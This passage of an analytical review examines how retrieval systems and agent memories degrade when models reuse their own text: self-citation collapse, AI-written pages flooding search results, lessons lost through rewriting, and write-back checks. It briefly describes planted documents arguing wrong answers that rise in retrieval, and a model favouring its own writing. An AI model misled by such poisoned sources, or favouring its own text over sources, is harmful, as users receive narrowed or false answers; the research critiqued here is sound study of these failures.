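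The model's own articles might simply be better than the original pages. To check this, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The model's articles scored 1.23 points higher on answering the question directly and 0.78 higher on relevance. The two groups tied on accuracy, and the original pages were slightly more specific. They then kept only the 193 sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these, the citation rate was 38.2% for the model's own articles and 13.3% for the originals.

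They also fitted a regression to separate the possible causes:

$$c = \beta_0 + \beta_s s + \beta_a a + \sum_{j=1}^{8} \gamma_j q_j$$

Here $c$ is a source's citation rate and $q_1$ to $q_8$ are its quality scores. The variable $s$ is 1 if the model wrote the source and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if the source is an AI-written page from the web. The estimate for $\beta_s$ was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.29, while $\beta_a$ was −0.01 and not statistically significant. So sources the model wrote had a citation rate about 26 percentage points higher than other sources with equal quality scores.

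Druck and Smith take this as a sign of self-bias, meaning that a model favours its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found this bias when models grade texts. But as Druck and Smith acknowledge, the experiment can't show whether the model favours the style of its articles or their content. It may well be the content, because each article is an expanded answer to the same question, drawn from nearly the same sources. The article therefore contains most of what the model would have written anyway, and the model can cite it for almost every point. An AI-written page from the web wasn't written to answer that question from those sources.

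The study did not include an article of the same kind by a different author. If Claude wrote an article from the same sources and GPT-5.2 cited it as often as its own, self-preference would not be the explanation. Druck and Smith name this experiment as future work. In early trials, though, they found that Search collapsed faster when it returned larger pieces of text, which they think supports the idea that an article gets its influence from answering directly and completely.

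The two explanations have different consequences for a curator. If the cause is the model's bias toward its own style, a team could have one model write the pages and another answer from them. If the cause is that the pages answer the question completely, switching models won't help, because a good FAQ entry is supposed to do that. Druck and Smith also cite a 2025 simulation by Wang and colleagues in which different models that shared a retrieval database became more alike over time, so using a second model is probably not enough protection.

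The way models summarise may add to the effect. Druck and Smith counted how many of ten sources and how many of ten answers mentioned a given name. Names generally appeared in more answers than sources, and the number of answers levelled off once about five sources mentioned the name. If a system saved its answers, a name that half the sources mention would therefore appear in most of the system's own articles.

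### Lost variety and lost accuracy

The study measures whether answers become the same, not whether they become false. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because those have one right answer, so the responses should agree from the start. *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, an Axios report on the study, points out that people don't want varied answers when they ask what time a shop closes.

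Most of a support team's questions are like that. If ten customers ask how long they have to return a laptop, they should all get the same answer. But customers may also ask, "Which of your laptops is best for a student?" A chatbot that saved its recommendations could settle on three models out of thirty, chosen partly by chance, and the company would see sales of the others fall without knowing why.

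The simulations also add no new text from outside. In a real corpus, the manufacturer would send new data sheets, customers would write reviews, and the three favoured laptops would eventually go out of production. Druck and Smith left these changes out because including them would have meant choosing many more settings. New documents might slow or prevent the collapse, but they would have to compete with a growing number of the system's own articles, so the outcome probably depends on how quickly each kind of text arrives.

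Some of the other design choices work against the researchers' own conclusion. In 68 preliminary experiments, collapse came sooner with short answers, with raw answers stored instead of articles, and sometimes with smaller models. The reported experiments avoid these settings. However, a simulation often cost $5 or more, so the team ran most questions only once per set-up. It also tried no prompts designed to keep answers varied.

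Druck and Smith's study hasn't been peer reviewed. Their company sells advice on AI search, as Axios also notes, so it benefits if clients worry about dropping out of AI answers. However, the raw data are public, and the effect is large enough that small choices in the analysis are unlikely to have produced it. I trust the finding that answers narrow in these conditions more than the claim that the internet is heading the same way. Druck and Smith say they haven't shown that the narrowing is already happening outside their simulations.

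### When AI-written pages fill the search results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work at the search company NAVER, studied a related problem in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, using questions that do have reference answers. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a large set of search queries, and collected ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5 nano then wrote 20 more pages per question by combining random selections of the originals. The researchers told it to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means making pages rank highly in search results, and to include distinctive keywords from the original pages.

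The researchers added these pages one at a time and looked at the top ten results. They compared BM25 with a ranker that used GPT-5 nano to order the candidates. Answer accuracy is the share of final answers that a larger model, GPT-5 mini, judged to match the reference.

| AI-written share of the pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, model ranker | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, model ranker |
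|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

When 67% of the pages in the pool were AI-written, about 80% of the results were too. Choosing ten pages at random would have given 67% on average, so AI-written pages were overrepresented, but less than the paper's title suggests. Yu and colleagues write that nearly all of the retrieved evidence was synthetic, though about two of the ten results still came from the original pages.

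Accuracy hardly changed, which isn't surprising because the new pages were more often correct than the ones they displaced. GPT-5 mini judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the original web pages, presumably because a page that combines several sources is more likely to include the answer. Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy", since the scores stay level while the system comes to depend on fewer independent sources. The experiment doesn't test the danger of that dependence, because GPT-5 nano wrote only from the original pages, so errors couldn't build up from one generation of AI-written pages to the next.

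This makes it reasonably representative of Tencent's LLM-Wiki just after compilation, when every page is one step from its source and the answers are good. It is less informative about a wiki to which a model keeps adding its own answers.

BM25 showed early resistance to model-written text in the Spiral of Silence simulation, giving it between 20% and 58% of the top places, far less than BGE did. That resistance had also disappeared by the end of NAVER's test, where BM25 did no better than the model ranker. The likely reason is the keywords in the writing instructions, because BM25 counts shared words and so ranks any text that repeats them higher.

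In a second experiment, the added pages were deliberately bad. GPT-5 nano wrote clickbait without looking at any sources, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. These pages made up 24.3% of BM25's top ten results when they were half the pool, and 19.0% when they were two thirds. The model ranker kept their share below 0.1% throughout. The answering model cited almost none of the added pages that BM25 returned, but accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

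Yu and colleagues conclude that model rankers can detect and suppress such pages, using more computing power. They may be right about clickbait. It's less clear that the ranker could tell when pages were false, because GPT-5 mini judged 38.4% of the bad pages to be correct, and the ranker rejected those along with the rest. It probably reacted to their style or their poor fit with the question. But when Chen and colleagues planted documents that argued for a specific wrong answer to each question, those documents quickly rose to the top, as the correct ones had. A ranker may therefore fail to reject a well-written page that gives the wrong refund period.

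### Detecting AI-written text

Druck and Smith list several possible remedies but tested none. Chen and colleagues added two filters to their simulation but make no claim for either in their conclusions. The case for most remedies therefore rests on what the experiments suggest about the cause.

The most direct remedy would be to detect AI-written pages and keep them out of the results. According to GPTZero, 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 were AI-written, up from 38.9% in January, so a strict filter would remove many sources. If Druck and Smith are right, most of those removals would be unnecessary, because AI-written pages from the web had little more influence than human-written ones. The filter would need to catch nearly all of the system's own text. The model adds about 29 articles in a Search run, so a detector that found 95% of them would still miss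 one or two, and in Replace One a single article was enough to start the collapse.

Detectors are also less reliable outside the laboratory. Druck and Smith cite research by Dugan and colleagues in which deliberately disguised text and text from unfamiliar models easily fooled detectors, and note that AI-written text that a person has edited has been studied less. A detector could instead compare each page with the answer the system would give and flag close matches, but a page may match that answer because both are correct.

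A curator can label its own pages as it writes them, so it doesn't need a detector for those. AI-influenced text from other sources is harder to identify. A contractor may send a product guide written with the same model the company uses, or an employee may ask the chatbot for the main points and then write the document by hand. In the second case a detector would find nothing, because a person did write the text. Druck and Smith think such documents could narrow answers too. Axios describes a Wharton study that found a similar effect among people who used ChatGPT as a research partner. Their individual ideas were stronger, but as a group they tended to converge on similar ones.

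In *RetrieverGuard*, Chen and Zhang address a slightly different detection problem, misinformation. They tried to make the retriever itself better at telling authentic text from text generated by a language model, and built a collection of human-written texts and highly deceptive AI-written ones for this purpose. A correct FAQ entry isn't deceptive, so a retriever that had learned to avoid deceptive text might still return ten such entries and leave out the policy.

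Yu and colleagues suggest checking each page with a perplexity filter before it enters the index, which takes little computation. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and fluent model-written text tends to have low perplexity. The filter would flag pages that have low perplexity and cite few sources. They haven't tested this, and in a company's collection it might wrongly flag returns policies and legal notices, which are also full of stock phrases and seldom cite anything.

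### Varying the results and lowering the rank of derived pages

A second approach leaves AI-written text in the corpus but stops it from filling the prompt. The blog post *Provenance Debt in AI Knowledge Bases* (tianpan.co, 2026) proposes a similarity check when documents arrive. If a corpus has ten AI-written summaries of the same three papers, the check keeps one and discards the others. Such a filter would have had many documents to remove in the Spiral of Silence simulation, where a measure of overlap between the top five results rose from 27.5 to 78.2 on Natural Questions in the run with successively larger models.

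Removing near-duplicates should also reduce the effect that Schuster and colleagues found, in which models gave more weight to a claim because it appeared twice. But it wouldn't stop the first article, which isn't a duplicate of anything. Removing near-duplicates can also discard too much. Two policy pages that differ only in "14 days" and "30 days" look almost identical, and one of them may be the update. Druck and Smith point out that results can be varied only if the corpus contains varied and relevant text. Ten sources that agree may have copied one another, or they may all be right.

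A third approach is to lower the rank of derived documents. The same blog post suggests removing the advantage they get from being well formatted, but advises against excluding them, since one may be the best available answer. No one has tried lowering their rank in a feedback loop. The closest test is the one on health documents, where trust levels barely reduced the share of planted pages.

The RAG Collapse results also suggest that moving the FAQ from first place to fourth would do little as long as the chatbot still reads it. In Replace One, the researchers put the article straight into the prompt, with no ranking, and the model still cited it far more than the other sources. Limiting the number of derived pages per prompt would be more effective, but even a limit of one would let in a single article, which was enough to set off many of the collapses.

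A fourth possibility is to ask the model for varied answers or train it to give them. Druck and Smith also mention this but leave it for later work. It suits the question about student laptops better than the one about refunds, where a chatbot told to vary its answers could invent a second deadline.

A curator could also break the loop by answering customers from its own pages but going back to the raw sources whenever it writes or revises a page, so that no derived document is based on another. The first replacement in Replace All gives a rough idea of the effect. At that point every source was an article the model had written from answers based on the original pages, and 28.7% of entity questions had collapsed. After eight more rounds, in which the model based its articles on earlier articles, 88.1% had collapsed. Writing only from raw sources would thus leave some narrowing but might avoid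 most of it. However, the model would have to reread the sources for every revision, which is the work Karpathy wanted the wiki to save.

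## What does repeated rewriting do to stored knowledge?

A curator that goes back to the raw sources for every revision also avoids gradually losing detail. Suppose the company's policy reads, "Customers may return opened software only if the disc is faulty." The curator's first FAQ entry says that the shop doesn't usually take back opened software. A month later, the curator shortens the page to make room for a delivery rule. Working from its own entry, it writes that the shop doesn't take back software. Neither edit looks careless, but the exception for faulty discs is gone, and no later edit can restore it from the page alone.

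If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability 98%, independently of the others, the detail survives $n$ rewrites with probability $0.98^n$, which is about 36% after 50. If the curator instead wrote the fiftieth version directly from the policy, the probability would still be 98%. Real losses can be much more uneven than this calculation assumes.

### Context collapse

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of notes being lost through rewriting. An AI agent was tested on AppWorld, where it completes tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. It kept notes on what had worked using a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has the model rewrite all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, a rewrite had cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy had fallen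 to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes at all. The paper calls this context collapse. It shows the collapse in only one run of one method, so we can't tell from these figures how often it happens.

Their remedy, ACE, stores the notes as a list of short items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, one model call draws lessons from the attempt and another turns them into a few new or changed items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. Since the model never rewrites the whole list, it can't erase the list in one step.

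DeepSeek-V3.1 scored an average of 42.4% on AppWorld without notes, 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 56.1% with ACE (59.5% if ACE first practised on training tasks). Some of ACE's lead may come from its separate step for drawing lessons. ACE's small edits also saved money. On a task of labelling financial documents, updating the notes cost $2.90 with ACE and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

But when ACE had no correct answers to learn from, its accuracy on the same financial task was 67.3%, below the model's 70.7% without notes. Itemised edits preserve whatever is in the list, including wrong lessons.

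### When good experience becomes bad memory

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ruled out poor experience as the cause of such failures. An agent that learns from its own mistakes will write down some bad advice, so they used only experience they knew to be useful. The model either had already solved the problems without memory or received the correct solutions.

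Their main test uses ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one into the other. The team generated puzzles from six families, which differ in which objects the rule selects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame. Because the researchers knew each puzzle's family, they could see when the model had grouped unrelated puzzles together.

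They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model wrote general lessons from the correct solutions to those very puzzles, then tried them again with the lessons in its prompt. When it wrote the lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved 18 of the 19. When it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract says the model fails on 54% of the puzzles, but the main text gives 54% as the share it still solves.)

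Over ten repeats of the experiment, the model averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one go and 55.8% with step-by-step updates, a gap of 14 points instead of 42. Part of the fall from 100% probably comes from how the team chose the puzzles, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time, with or without memory. A larger test handles this better by using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its attempts without memory.

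| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

A model with an even chance of solving a puzzle would almost certainly solve it at least once in ten runs, so bad luck can't explain the 11 puzzles it never solved. The average hardly moved after the first pass because accuracy on the other 22 puzzles rose to about 83%. The lessons helped the model with some puzzles but left it unable to solve others. Rewriting an FAQ could have the same effect if it made the answers to common questions clearer but removed the one that a customer with a faulty disc needs. The average score could stay level despite that loss.

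### Lessons against the original records

If rewriting causes the damage, an agent that keeps its original records should do better. WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a described product, allows this comparison. An agent using Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which turns past attempts into general workflows, completed 64% of 50 test purchases when it had 8 past attempts to learn from. With 128, it completed 20%, the same as with no memory. Agents given the records themselves in their prompts did not decline in this way.

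The next table gives the average reward out of 100 in a related comparison on WebShop.

| Model | No memory | All records in the prompt | AWM workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 | 47 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 53 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 59 | 32 |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues count AWM as beaten in all three rows, because a selection of 32 records scored 63 with GPT-5 mini. But they tried six ways of presenting the records, so the best score is probably partly due to luck. The records also weren't entirely raw, because the model had condensed each attempt into a short summary. It didn't rewrite those summaries afterward, whereas AWM merged many attempts into shared workflows.

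A single bad entry can cause much of the harm. One AWM workflow led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something, and deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

### Order and grouping

The quality of the lessons also depended on how the researchers fed in the records. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, lessons that the model updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons it wrote from all the records at once. The model did better when it wrote separate lessons for each type of task, and the lessons got worse faster when a batch mixed several types. Even lessons first written by GPT-5.4 got worse when the much smaller GPT-5 nano continued to update them.

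Larger batches helped on the ARC-AGI puzzles. After 400 updating steps, the model solved 43.2% of new puzzles if it had to rewrite its lessons after every puzzle and 59.0% if it received 32 puzzles at a time. For the support team, this suggests collecting a month's changes to the refund rules and revising the refund pages together, unless any are urgent.

### How the lessons go wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three mechanisms:

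- **Wrong grouping.** When the model had to write lessons at every step, it often merged puzzles from different families. When it could keep the original puzzles instead, it eventually sorted them correctly, but needed 568 examples before its store covered all six families.
- **Lost conditions.** A lesson loses the conditions under which it applies and then interferes with neighbouring tasks. In ALFWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. The missing exception for faulty discs is the same kind of error.
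- **Overfitting.** When the model saw puzzles from only one family, its lessons worked on exact repeats and failed on simple variations.

*RIZZ* (2026) proposes a way to limit the second problem. Its method keeps separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, wider families of tasks and the whole agent. A rule needs evidence from several groups before it moves up to a wider playbook. A company could likewise keep each country's rules on a separate page until someone has confirmed that they are the same.

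The researchers also tried to find out which part of an update causes the loss. They restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do as it updated its lessons after every puzzle, then tested it on 50 new puzzles. Without memory, it scored 38.6%.

| What the model may do in an update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
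| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

These figures don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that rewriting lessons in place is the most damaging step. Stopping the rewriting gained 6.8 points, about as much as the default score typically varied between runs, and then hiding the old lessons from the model gained another 20. Old lessons that mislead the model as it writes new ones therefore seem to matter at least as much. But hiding them isn't practical. It no longer helped with eight puzzles per update, and because the model couldn't see what it had already written, it produced nearly five times as many entries, which eventually no longer fit in the prompt. Deleting lessons without rewriting the rest is easier to recommend, since it beat only adding lessons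 with both one and eight puzzles per update.

### Remedies and stronger models

The main remedy in the study is to keep the original records and let the model decide whether to write any lessons. The model mostly stored records and wrote few lessons. The records accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and lessons alone never did better than no memory. According to the abstract, agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons, but the results over ten runs do not support this. Accuracy was 49.0% with the choice and 43.2% without it at one puzzle per update, 39.8% and 47.8% at eight, and 55.4% and 59.0% at 32. The evidence for keeping records is therefore much stronger than the evidence for letting the model manage them.

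The team also used GEPA, a method that improves prompts automatically, on an agent whose lessons had already become faulty. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. GEPA's final prompt instructed the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning, so most of the improvement may come from using the faulty memory less.

Long prompts don't explain the decline. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with unrelated puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Stronger models declined too, although they lost fewer points from their best scores. Four models ran as coding agents with full control of their memory:

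| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The paper says every model's score falls to or below its level without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above that level. Measuring from the best score also exaggerates the decline, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. The test had only 50 puzzles, so a 10-point change is a difference of five puzzles.

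ACE's score also fell in these tests. On AppWorld with GPT-5.4 mini, it ended 50 points below its peak, the largest drop among the seven memory systems tested. Small edits may prevent a sudden collapse, but they can't restore details the model left out when it first wrote a lesson from an attempt.

### Imitating past records

Original records worked well in those experiments partly because the solutions in them were correct. An agent's records of its own work also include failures. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that store each task with the answer they gave and never rewrite these records. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans a route for a self-driving car, and a third identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, each agent retrieves the most similar old tasks and uses their answers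 as examples.

The more a new task resembled an old one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the old answer, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. This helps when the old answer was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and store the result, which can mislead it again. To measure this in the driving agent, the team retrieved the same records but replaced the agent's routes with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time if the agent stored everything or let a language model decide what to store.

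The next table compares several storage rules for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The number in brackets is the final size of the store.

| What the store keeps | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of examples | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Every answer | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Answers that a language model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
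| Answers that match the known solution | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| The same, minus records that led to poor answers | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| The same, minus rarely used records too | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

For hospital records, the last rule scored best while keeping about a tenth as many records as storing everything did. A company can therefore shrink a store without rewriting its contents.

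However, the bottom three rows depend on a nearly perfect judge. Xiong and colleagues call it human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each answer with the known solution. When a language model judged the answers instead, deleting records that it linked to poor answers cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. An unreliable judge removes good records along with bad ones, and a support team has no list of correct answers to compare with.

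### Semantic drift

Rewriting can also change what a statement means while keeping it about the same length. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call this semantic drift in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. In their example, a user says "I like mild spicy food". The agent later records that the user likes spicy food, then that they love very spicy food, and eventually recommends wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli. Each version is close to the one before it, so a check that compares only consecutive versions could pass them all.

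The paper therefore measures drift against a fixed reference:

$$\delta(M_T, K) = 1 - \text{sim}(E(M_T), E(K))$$

Here $M_T$ is the memory after $T$ updates and $K$ is the truth, in practice a ledger of original observations that nobody may change. $E$ turns each text into a vector, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A higher $\delta$ suggests more drift. The measure could easily miss the errors that matter most to a support team, because a wrong refund period barely changes a page's vector. $\delta$ could also rise when a summary correctly leaves out irrelevant material.

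The proposed framework, SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory), places checks between the agent and its memory. A write check rejects updates that contradict protected core facts. A read filter drops notes that are too old, come from an untrusted source or belong to someone else. The system also periodically corrects its working memory by comparing it with the ledger. Only this last safeguard deals directly with the spicy food example. The write check would accept "loves very spicy food" unless the original preference was stored as a core fact.

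Lam and colleagues support periodic correction with a short proof sketch. If each update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total after $T$ updates is at most $T\varepsilon$. If the system corrects its memory every $N$ updates, at most $N\varepsilon$ of new error can build up between corrections, plus whatever the corrections miss. With 300 updates and a correction after every 10, the limit on new error is 30 times lower. But the proof assumes that the correction works, which is the difficult part when a language model does the correcting. And $T\varepsilon$ is a worst case, so it doesn't show that uncorrected memories drift that far.

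The paper reports no experiments but makes three predictions for others to test: the safeguards would keep drift within a limit, access rules would reduce leaks between users, and the checks would slow down writing. It also acknowledges that a strict write check may reject real changes, such as a new address.

### When rewriting is still worthwhile

Most of the evidence that rewriting loses knowledge concerns lessons about how to do a task. Facts such as a refund period may survive better, because a curator can copy them word for word. Tencent's LLM-Wiki showed that rewritten pages can also help with questions that span several documents.

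A summary is also cheaper to read. An agent processed about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task with ACE's detailed notes and 172,000 without them. The provider's cache of repeated text cut the bill for those tokens by 83%, but caching helps only when successive prompts begin with the same text, which is less common when each question retrieves different documents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues add that some tasks need only a short instruction or a single rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who make the strongest case for original records, accept that an agent can't add to them forever and will need some form of summary to apply old experience to new problems.

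Storing the originals costs a company little compared with putting them all in a prompt. The curator can search its summaries first and open the policy itself when the exact wording matters or a page needs revising. But keeping the originals creates a legal problem, because a ledger that nobody may change is hard to reconcile with a customer's right to have their personal data erased. This problem is more likely with old support tickets than with a refund policy.

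## Can checks before writing keep errors out?

A curator that keeps its raw sources can compare each new text with them before storing it. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports checking at that point. It traces wrong answers about LoCoMo dialogues to the first step that failed. When a system answered a question that the dialogue couldn't settle, 97.7% of the errors began when the notes were written. In one example, a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better, and the system stores the general claim that ibuprofen works for headaches. When the dialogue did contain the answer, 63.8% of the errors began in retrieval, which a check before writing can't fix. Assigning each error to the earliest failed step raises the share attributed to writing, but a false note also affects every later answer that draws on it.

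### The three checks in Bidirectional RAG

Bidirectional RAG, which Chinthala published in December 2025, saves its own answers to the corpus if they pass three checks. Suppose the support team's chatbot has just told a customer how returns of opened software work. The checks determine whether the system keeps that answer.

The grounding check uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a small model estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. For each sentence $s$ in the answer $y$, the check finds the retrieved document $x$ that supports it best. It then averages over the set of sentences $S$:

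$$\text{grounding}(y, X) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max_{x \in X} P_{\text{NLI}}(\text{entail} \mid x, s)$$

The answer needs a score of at least 0.65. The attribution check looks at the answer's citations and calculates the share that refer to documents the retriever really returned:

$$\text{attribution}(y, X) = \frac{|\text{citations}(y) \cap \text{IDs}(X)|}{|\text{citations}(y)|}$$

Chinthala gives no threshold for this one. The novelty check compares the answer's vector with those of all documents $d$ in the corpus $D_t$, and requires a score of at least 0.10:

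$$\text{novelty}(y, D_t) = 1 - \max_{d \in D_t} \text{sim}(\text{emb}(y), \text{emb}(d))$$

The system rejects any answer that is more than 90% similar to a stored document. Whenever it rejects an answer, it records the reason and shows these notes to the model when the model answers later questions.

All three checks can fail. Because the grounding score is an average, well-supported sentences can make up for invented ones. If seven sentences of a ten-sentence answer score 0.95 and the other three score 0, the average is 0.665 and the answer passes. The attribution check would accept a citation to the returns policy after a sentence about delivery times, as long as the policy was among the retrieved documents. The novelty check, like any filter for near-duplicates, could reject a correction that changes only the refund period.

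### What the coverage figures measure

Chinthala compared this system with ordinary RAG and with a version that saved every answer unchecked. The test used 500 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and programming questions from Stack Overflow. He ran everything three times with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

| System | Coverage | Documents added | Citation F1 | Time per question |
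|---|---|---|---|---|
| No write-back | 20.33% | 0 | 58.26% | 31.9 s |
| Unchecked write-back | 70.50% | 500 | 16.75% | 54.1 s |
| Checked write-back | 40.58% | 140 | 33.03% | 71.0 s |

Chinthala concludes that a RAG system can safely improve itself if it validates what it writes. The main evidence is that coverage doubled while the corpus grew by 72% less than it did without checks. But coverage is only the share of questions for which search finds a document within a fixed distance of the question. Any document that close counts, even if it is wrong or the system wrote it, and a saved answer to a similar question is bound to be close. The unchecked version had by far the highest coverage of the three.

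The results for each question set make the problem clearer.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No write-back | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| Unchecked write-back | 99.0% | 43.7% | 42.3% | 97.0% |
| Checked write-back | 37.0% | 20.3% | 20.7% | 84.3% |

On three of the four sets, the original corpus never had a document close enough to a question to count as relevant, so all of the coverage came from text the system had written. It's hard to see what the first saved answers on those sets were grounded in, since their supporting documents were not relevant to the question by the study's own measure. On Stack Overflow, the only set where the original corpus was useful, checked write-back raised coverage by 3 points.

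Chinthala doesn't report how many answers were correct, which is what a support team would most want to know. He defines the problem with limits on how much of the corpus can be false and how much can be model-written, but he reports neither share in the results. Citation F1, his closest measure of quality, was twice as high with the checks as without them. It was still 25 points lower than with the original corpus, so write-back made citations worse even when the system checked its answers first.

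The small model adds more uncertainty. A stronger one would probably write fewer false answers, but they might be harder to catch. The number of documents is also puzzling. Of each 500 questions, 400 were meant for building the corpus and 100 for testing, yet the unchecked system added 500 documents. If it also stored answers to the test questions, the measured coverage would be too high.

### A gate that uses known answers

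In *WRITEBACK-RAG*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy. Their system starts from questions with known answers and tries each one with and without retrieval. If retrieval helps, the system looks for documents that each improve the answer on their own, and a model condenses these into a passage of about 70 to 90 tokens. The new passages go into a separate index, which a team can remove without changing the original corpus.

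Lu and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model, RAG method and question set. Accuracy, or the equivalent score, rose in every one, by 2.14 points on average. For example, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 31.4% to 34.8% with Gemma 3 12B and ordinary retrieval. Model-written text can therefore improve a corpus, at least when the model works from original documents and does so only once.

However, the gates only select questions and source documents. Nothing checks the passage that the model then writes, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain invented details that the system later retrieves. Making the first gate's quality threshold stricter or looser changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so the gains are better evidence that condensing good sources helps than that the gate does.

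### ConsistencyGate

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, check each fact before an agent stores it in memory. They measure success by the contamination rate, the share of stored facts that are false when compared with their source:

$$\rho = \frac{|\{m \in M : m \text{ is false}\}|}{|M|}$$

where $M$ is the memory store and $m$ a fact in it. They argue that no score for usefulness can lower this rate. Suppose a conversation says that Alice graduated in 2012 and the agent notes 2015. The false note is just as relevant, new and recent as the true one would have been, so a gate that scores those qualities treats them alike. This is largely true even of A-MAC, whose score for word overlap with the source would barely register one wrong digit.

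ConsistencyGate asks a language model how strongly the source supports the fact, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tells it not to use outside knowledge. It asks $K$ times, normally five, and averages the scores:

$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Here $c$ is the source text and $s_k$ is the score from the $k$-th request. The gate admits the fact if the average score is at least 0.7. In the refund example, a draft note that gives customers 30 days might score 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0 against a policy that allows 14.

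The three test sets each contain equal numbers of true and false facts. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 true-false pairs from ten long conversations, such as "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" and the same sentence with "Germany" in place of "Sweden". MSC-Contam has 41 pairs from shorter chats in which people talk about themselves. MemContam has 1,000 true and 1,000 false facts about five short invented texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft log. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 32B, with the last two columns calculated from the published precision and recall.

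| Test set | Contamination without gate | Contamination with gate | Recall | True facts admitted | False facts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Contam | 50% | 34.1% | 0.58 | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| MSC-Contam | 50% | 36.7% | 0.93 | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 |
| MemContam | 50% | 1.2% | 1.00 | 1,000 of 1,000 | about 12 of 1,000 |

The MemContam result is excellent, but the task was easy. The texts are only a few sentences long, and one method of making a false fact was to add "which is incorrect" to a true one. Zhang and Li treat this figure as an upper bound.

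On the real conversations, the gate admitted 30% of the false facts in one set and 54% in the other. It admitted 44 facts in LoCoMo-Contam, so the margin of error on the contamination rate is about 14 points either way. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, "Melanie is into pottery" counts as false, although the memory lists pottery among her hobbies.

The set-up also gave the gate an advantage. Before the test, Zhang and Li loaded the correct version of every fact into the memory, and the gate searched that memory for evidence. When it judged the claim about Germany, the memory already held the sentence about Sweden. A new fact in a real conversation has no matching entry in memory. Pre-loading also means the conversation tests can't show whether the gate improves answers, since the correct facts were available with or without it. Word-overlap F1 on LoCoMo-Contam was 0.227 without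 the gate and 0.230 with it.

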